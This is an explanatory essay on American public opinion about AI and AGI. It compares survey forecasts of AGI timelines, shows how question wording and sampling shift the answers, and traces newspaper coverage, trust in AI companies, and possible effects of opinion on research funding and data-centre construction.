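The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI and animals, has surveyed Americans repeatedly since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the institute's respondents expect general intelligence, superintelligence and sentient AI within two to five years. However, the institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* states that respondents saw no definition of AGI or superintelligence. Some may have been thinking of systems only slightly better than ChatGPT.

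The polling company Public First asked Americans in two successive years when AI would reach human-level intelligence. The share who expected it by the end of the 2030s was 56% in the first year and 55% in the second.

In spring 2026 the public was more doubtful about AI progress than experts or superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), at least on a question narrower than AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. The institute also published AGI forecasts of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, but none from the public.

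| Survey | Asked in | What people had to date | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | 2018 | Machines better than the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks | 54% chance by 2028 | Even chance by about 2060, on other definitions |
| Sentience Institute | 2023 | AGI and superintelligence, undefined | Two to five years | Not asked |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 |

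The public's forecast of 2037 already looks too late. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that an Anthropic model could do tasks of three hours and six minutes at 80% reliability, which was already longer than the public's median forecast for the end of the year. If the time horizon doubled every 218 days, as METR once assumed, a model would reach eight hours about ten months later, well before even the superforecasters' date.

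The public also changed its mind less than the experts did. Twice between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the institute asked the same people how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, but the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Experts have also been predicting earlier dates for AGI, so the public may have become the more sceptical group without growing more sceptical itself. But the 2018 and 2026 questions are too different to show that this happened.

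### Why the answers vary so much

A clear definition can change the public's forecasts about AI by decades. In May 2024, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public the same question, with its terms defined, about when AI would have experiences of its own. The median answer in both groups was 2050. A year earlier, the median American in the Sentience Institute's survey had expected sentient AI in five years (Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*). The two questions are close in meaning, and public opinion is unlikely to have moved by more than 20 years in a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts' answers also depend on wording.

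The format of a survey question can by itself produce an early forecast. Someone with no idea when AGI will arrive may say "fifty-fifty" about whatever date comes first. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the first date was ten years away, and the median answer was 54%. People who said 50% for ten years then had to give higher figures for 20 and 50 years to be consistent. If the first date had been five years away, the public might have seemed to expect AGI even sooner.

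Many people have thought little about the subject before being polled. In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, only half of Americans had thought about AI's long-term effects with some frequency. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that around a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions when Pew offers that option. The Sentience Institute's question about sentient AI began "If you had to guess", which discourages people from answering "not sure". In the institute's 2024 survey, 40% weren't sure whether sentient AI was possible.

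Poll results also depend on where pollsters find their respondents. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to a nationally representative sample and to users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. In the representative sample, 48% reported no experience with robots or AI, compared with 16% on Prolific. Adjusting for factors such as age, income and politics did not reliably close the gap between the samples.

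Together, these problems make the public's dates weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. The surveys here are better evidence against the idea that most people dismiss AGI, since none found a majority doing so.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Nobody ran comparable polls in the 1990s and 2000s, so the best long record comes from newspaper articles. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people to label each one for optimism, pessimism, and particular hopes and fears.

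Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995, and began to rise steeply only in late 2009. In the early 2000s, the subjects most closely associated with AI in the newspaper included drones, robot vacuum cleaners and military vehicles, and later in the decade, search engines and voice recognition. In 2005, when Goertzel and Voss were looking for money to build a general AI, a reader would therefore have read about AI mostly as a feature of particular machines.

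Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then became less common. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s.

The timing suggests that newspaper coverage followed funding decisions more than it influenced them. The complaints about slow progress peaked a year after the market for Lisp machines collapsed, and just after DARPA gave up on its autonomous vehicle. When coverage rose in 2009, CIFAR had already been funding Hinton's neural network programme for five years. Fast and Horvitz could not say what caused the rise, though they note it followed advances in deep learning and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers worried about the future.

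One newspaper is a rough guide to public opinion. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in fear of losing control on Reddit between 2010 and 2015, but they did not check their other trends there. Some categories were also small, with only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years.

### Wanting AGI and trusting its makers

The Americans who gave such early dates in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey were divided about developing high-level machine intelligence, which 31% supported and 27% opposed. About a third expected it to do more harm than good, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad and might lead to human extinction.

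Only 23% of Americans trusted AI companies in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in 2026, citing a study by Bentley University and Gallup. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level (Gallup, 2026).

Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. The polling centre AP-NORC questioned 2,140 adults in late September 2026, and 64% held this view, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say "too fast". The result does not seem to depend on forcing people to choose, because Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) counted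 16% as "not sure" in February and still found that 63% chose "too quickly".

Someone who says AI is developing too fast might expect AGI next year or never, so that answer doesn't measure belief in AGI. It does suggest that people have noticed progress. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

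In February 2026, 54% of Americans also told YouGov (2026) that companies were investing too much in AI, and 4% said too little. Fund managers made a similar complaint in November, but the reasons may differ. They probably meant that the spending won't be profitable, while a truck driver, for example, may fear that AI will work well enough to replace drivers.

A June poll by the news platform Haystack News asked more directly about an AI bubble. *Americans Increasingly Alarmed About Tech Industry's Looming AI Bubble* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 55% of more than 4,100 respondents were "very concerned" and another 14.5% "somewhat concerned". Wilkins does not explain how Haystack News chose the respondents. If they were users who decided to answer, the large sample does little to make the result representative, because people worried about a bubble are more likely to click on a question about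 one.

### Legislators and public research budgets

Public opinion could affect research through the politicians who set budgets, but there is little evidence that it has done so for AI. Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, state that public opinion influences research funding, but their survey of 10,005 people in eight countries did not track research budgets. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which used Zhang and Dafoe's survey, said that the public had so far had little effect on debates about AI policy but would probably gain influence.

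The clearest historical case of public opinion affecting AI funding is the Mansfield Amendment, which came from worry about the military's influence on universities and had little to do with opinions about AI. In Britain, the research council that commissioned the Lighthill report relied on a mathematician's judgment rather than public opinion.

Voters today seem more likely to ask for regulation than for cuts to research. About 65% of Americans say the government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A politician who followed these priorities might spend more on research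 into controlling AI.

Politicians can ignore majority opinion on AI without much political damage. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, citing competition with China, although 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. His opponents have gained little from that disapproval, since 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well.

### Small shareholders

People who buy shares fund AI companies more directly than voters do. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its November sale for small investors, worth at most about $19 billion. If one American adult in twenty had taken part, each would have needed to invest only about $1,400. A company can therefore raise a great deal from the public even if most people distrust it.

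The mood of small investors may affect when a company sells shares, as OpenAI's advisers reportedly warned in June. The advisers were concerned about the share price, and there is no sign that they were worried about public opinion of AGI.

### Donations

The evidence about donations is mostly anecdotes about rich people such as Thiel and Musk. Both had formed their own views about AGI, so a poll would probably not have changed what they gave.

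Publicity has sometimes brought in investment, rather than donations, from people outside that circle. The newspaper column about Webmind attracted investors, and SingularityNET found buyers for its tokens during a cryptocurrency boom. These cases suggest that fundraisers gain more from a small, excited audience than from everyone's mild approval. They do not show whether the public's growing distrust has reduced donations to AI research or increased donations to groups that oppose it.

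### Local opposition to data centres

Local opposition can limit research without making anyone less willing to fund it. If a town refuses permission for a data centre, the company has to wait or build elsewhere, which makes computing scarcer or more expensive.

Support for data centres falls sharply if they raise electricity bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. A company could often afford to cover the $5 increase. For 100,000 households, this would cost $6 million a year, which is little for a company spending billions on the building and its chips. It would be harder to satisfy people who oppose AI itself. Pauketat (2026) reports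 in *2025 End of Year Summary* that people's trust in AI companies and fear of AI help to predict whether they support measures such as banning data centres.

Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centres had become a prominent issue in major midterm races by October 2026. The following month, Reuters linked fund managers' retreat from technology shares to fears that investment in data centres would slow after the elections. This is the most direct sign so far that voters' opinions can influence the people who finance AI, but it is evidence of investors' fears and doesn't show how many data centres went unbuilt.
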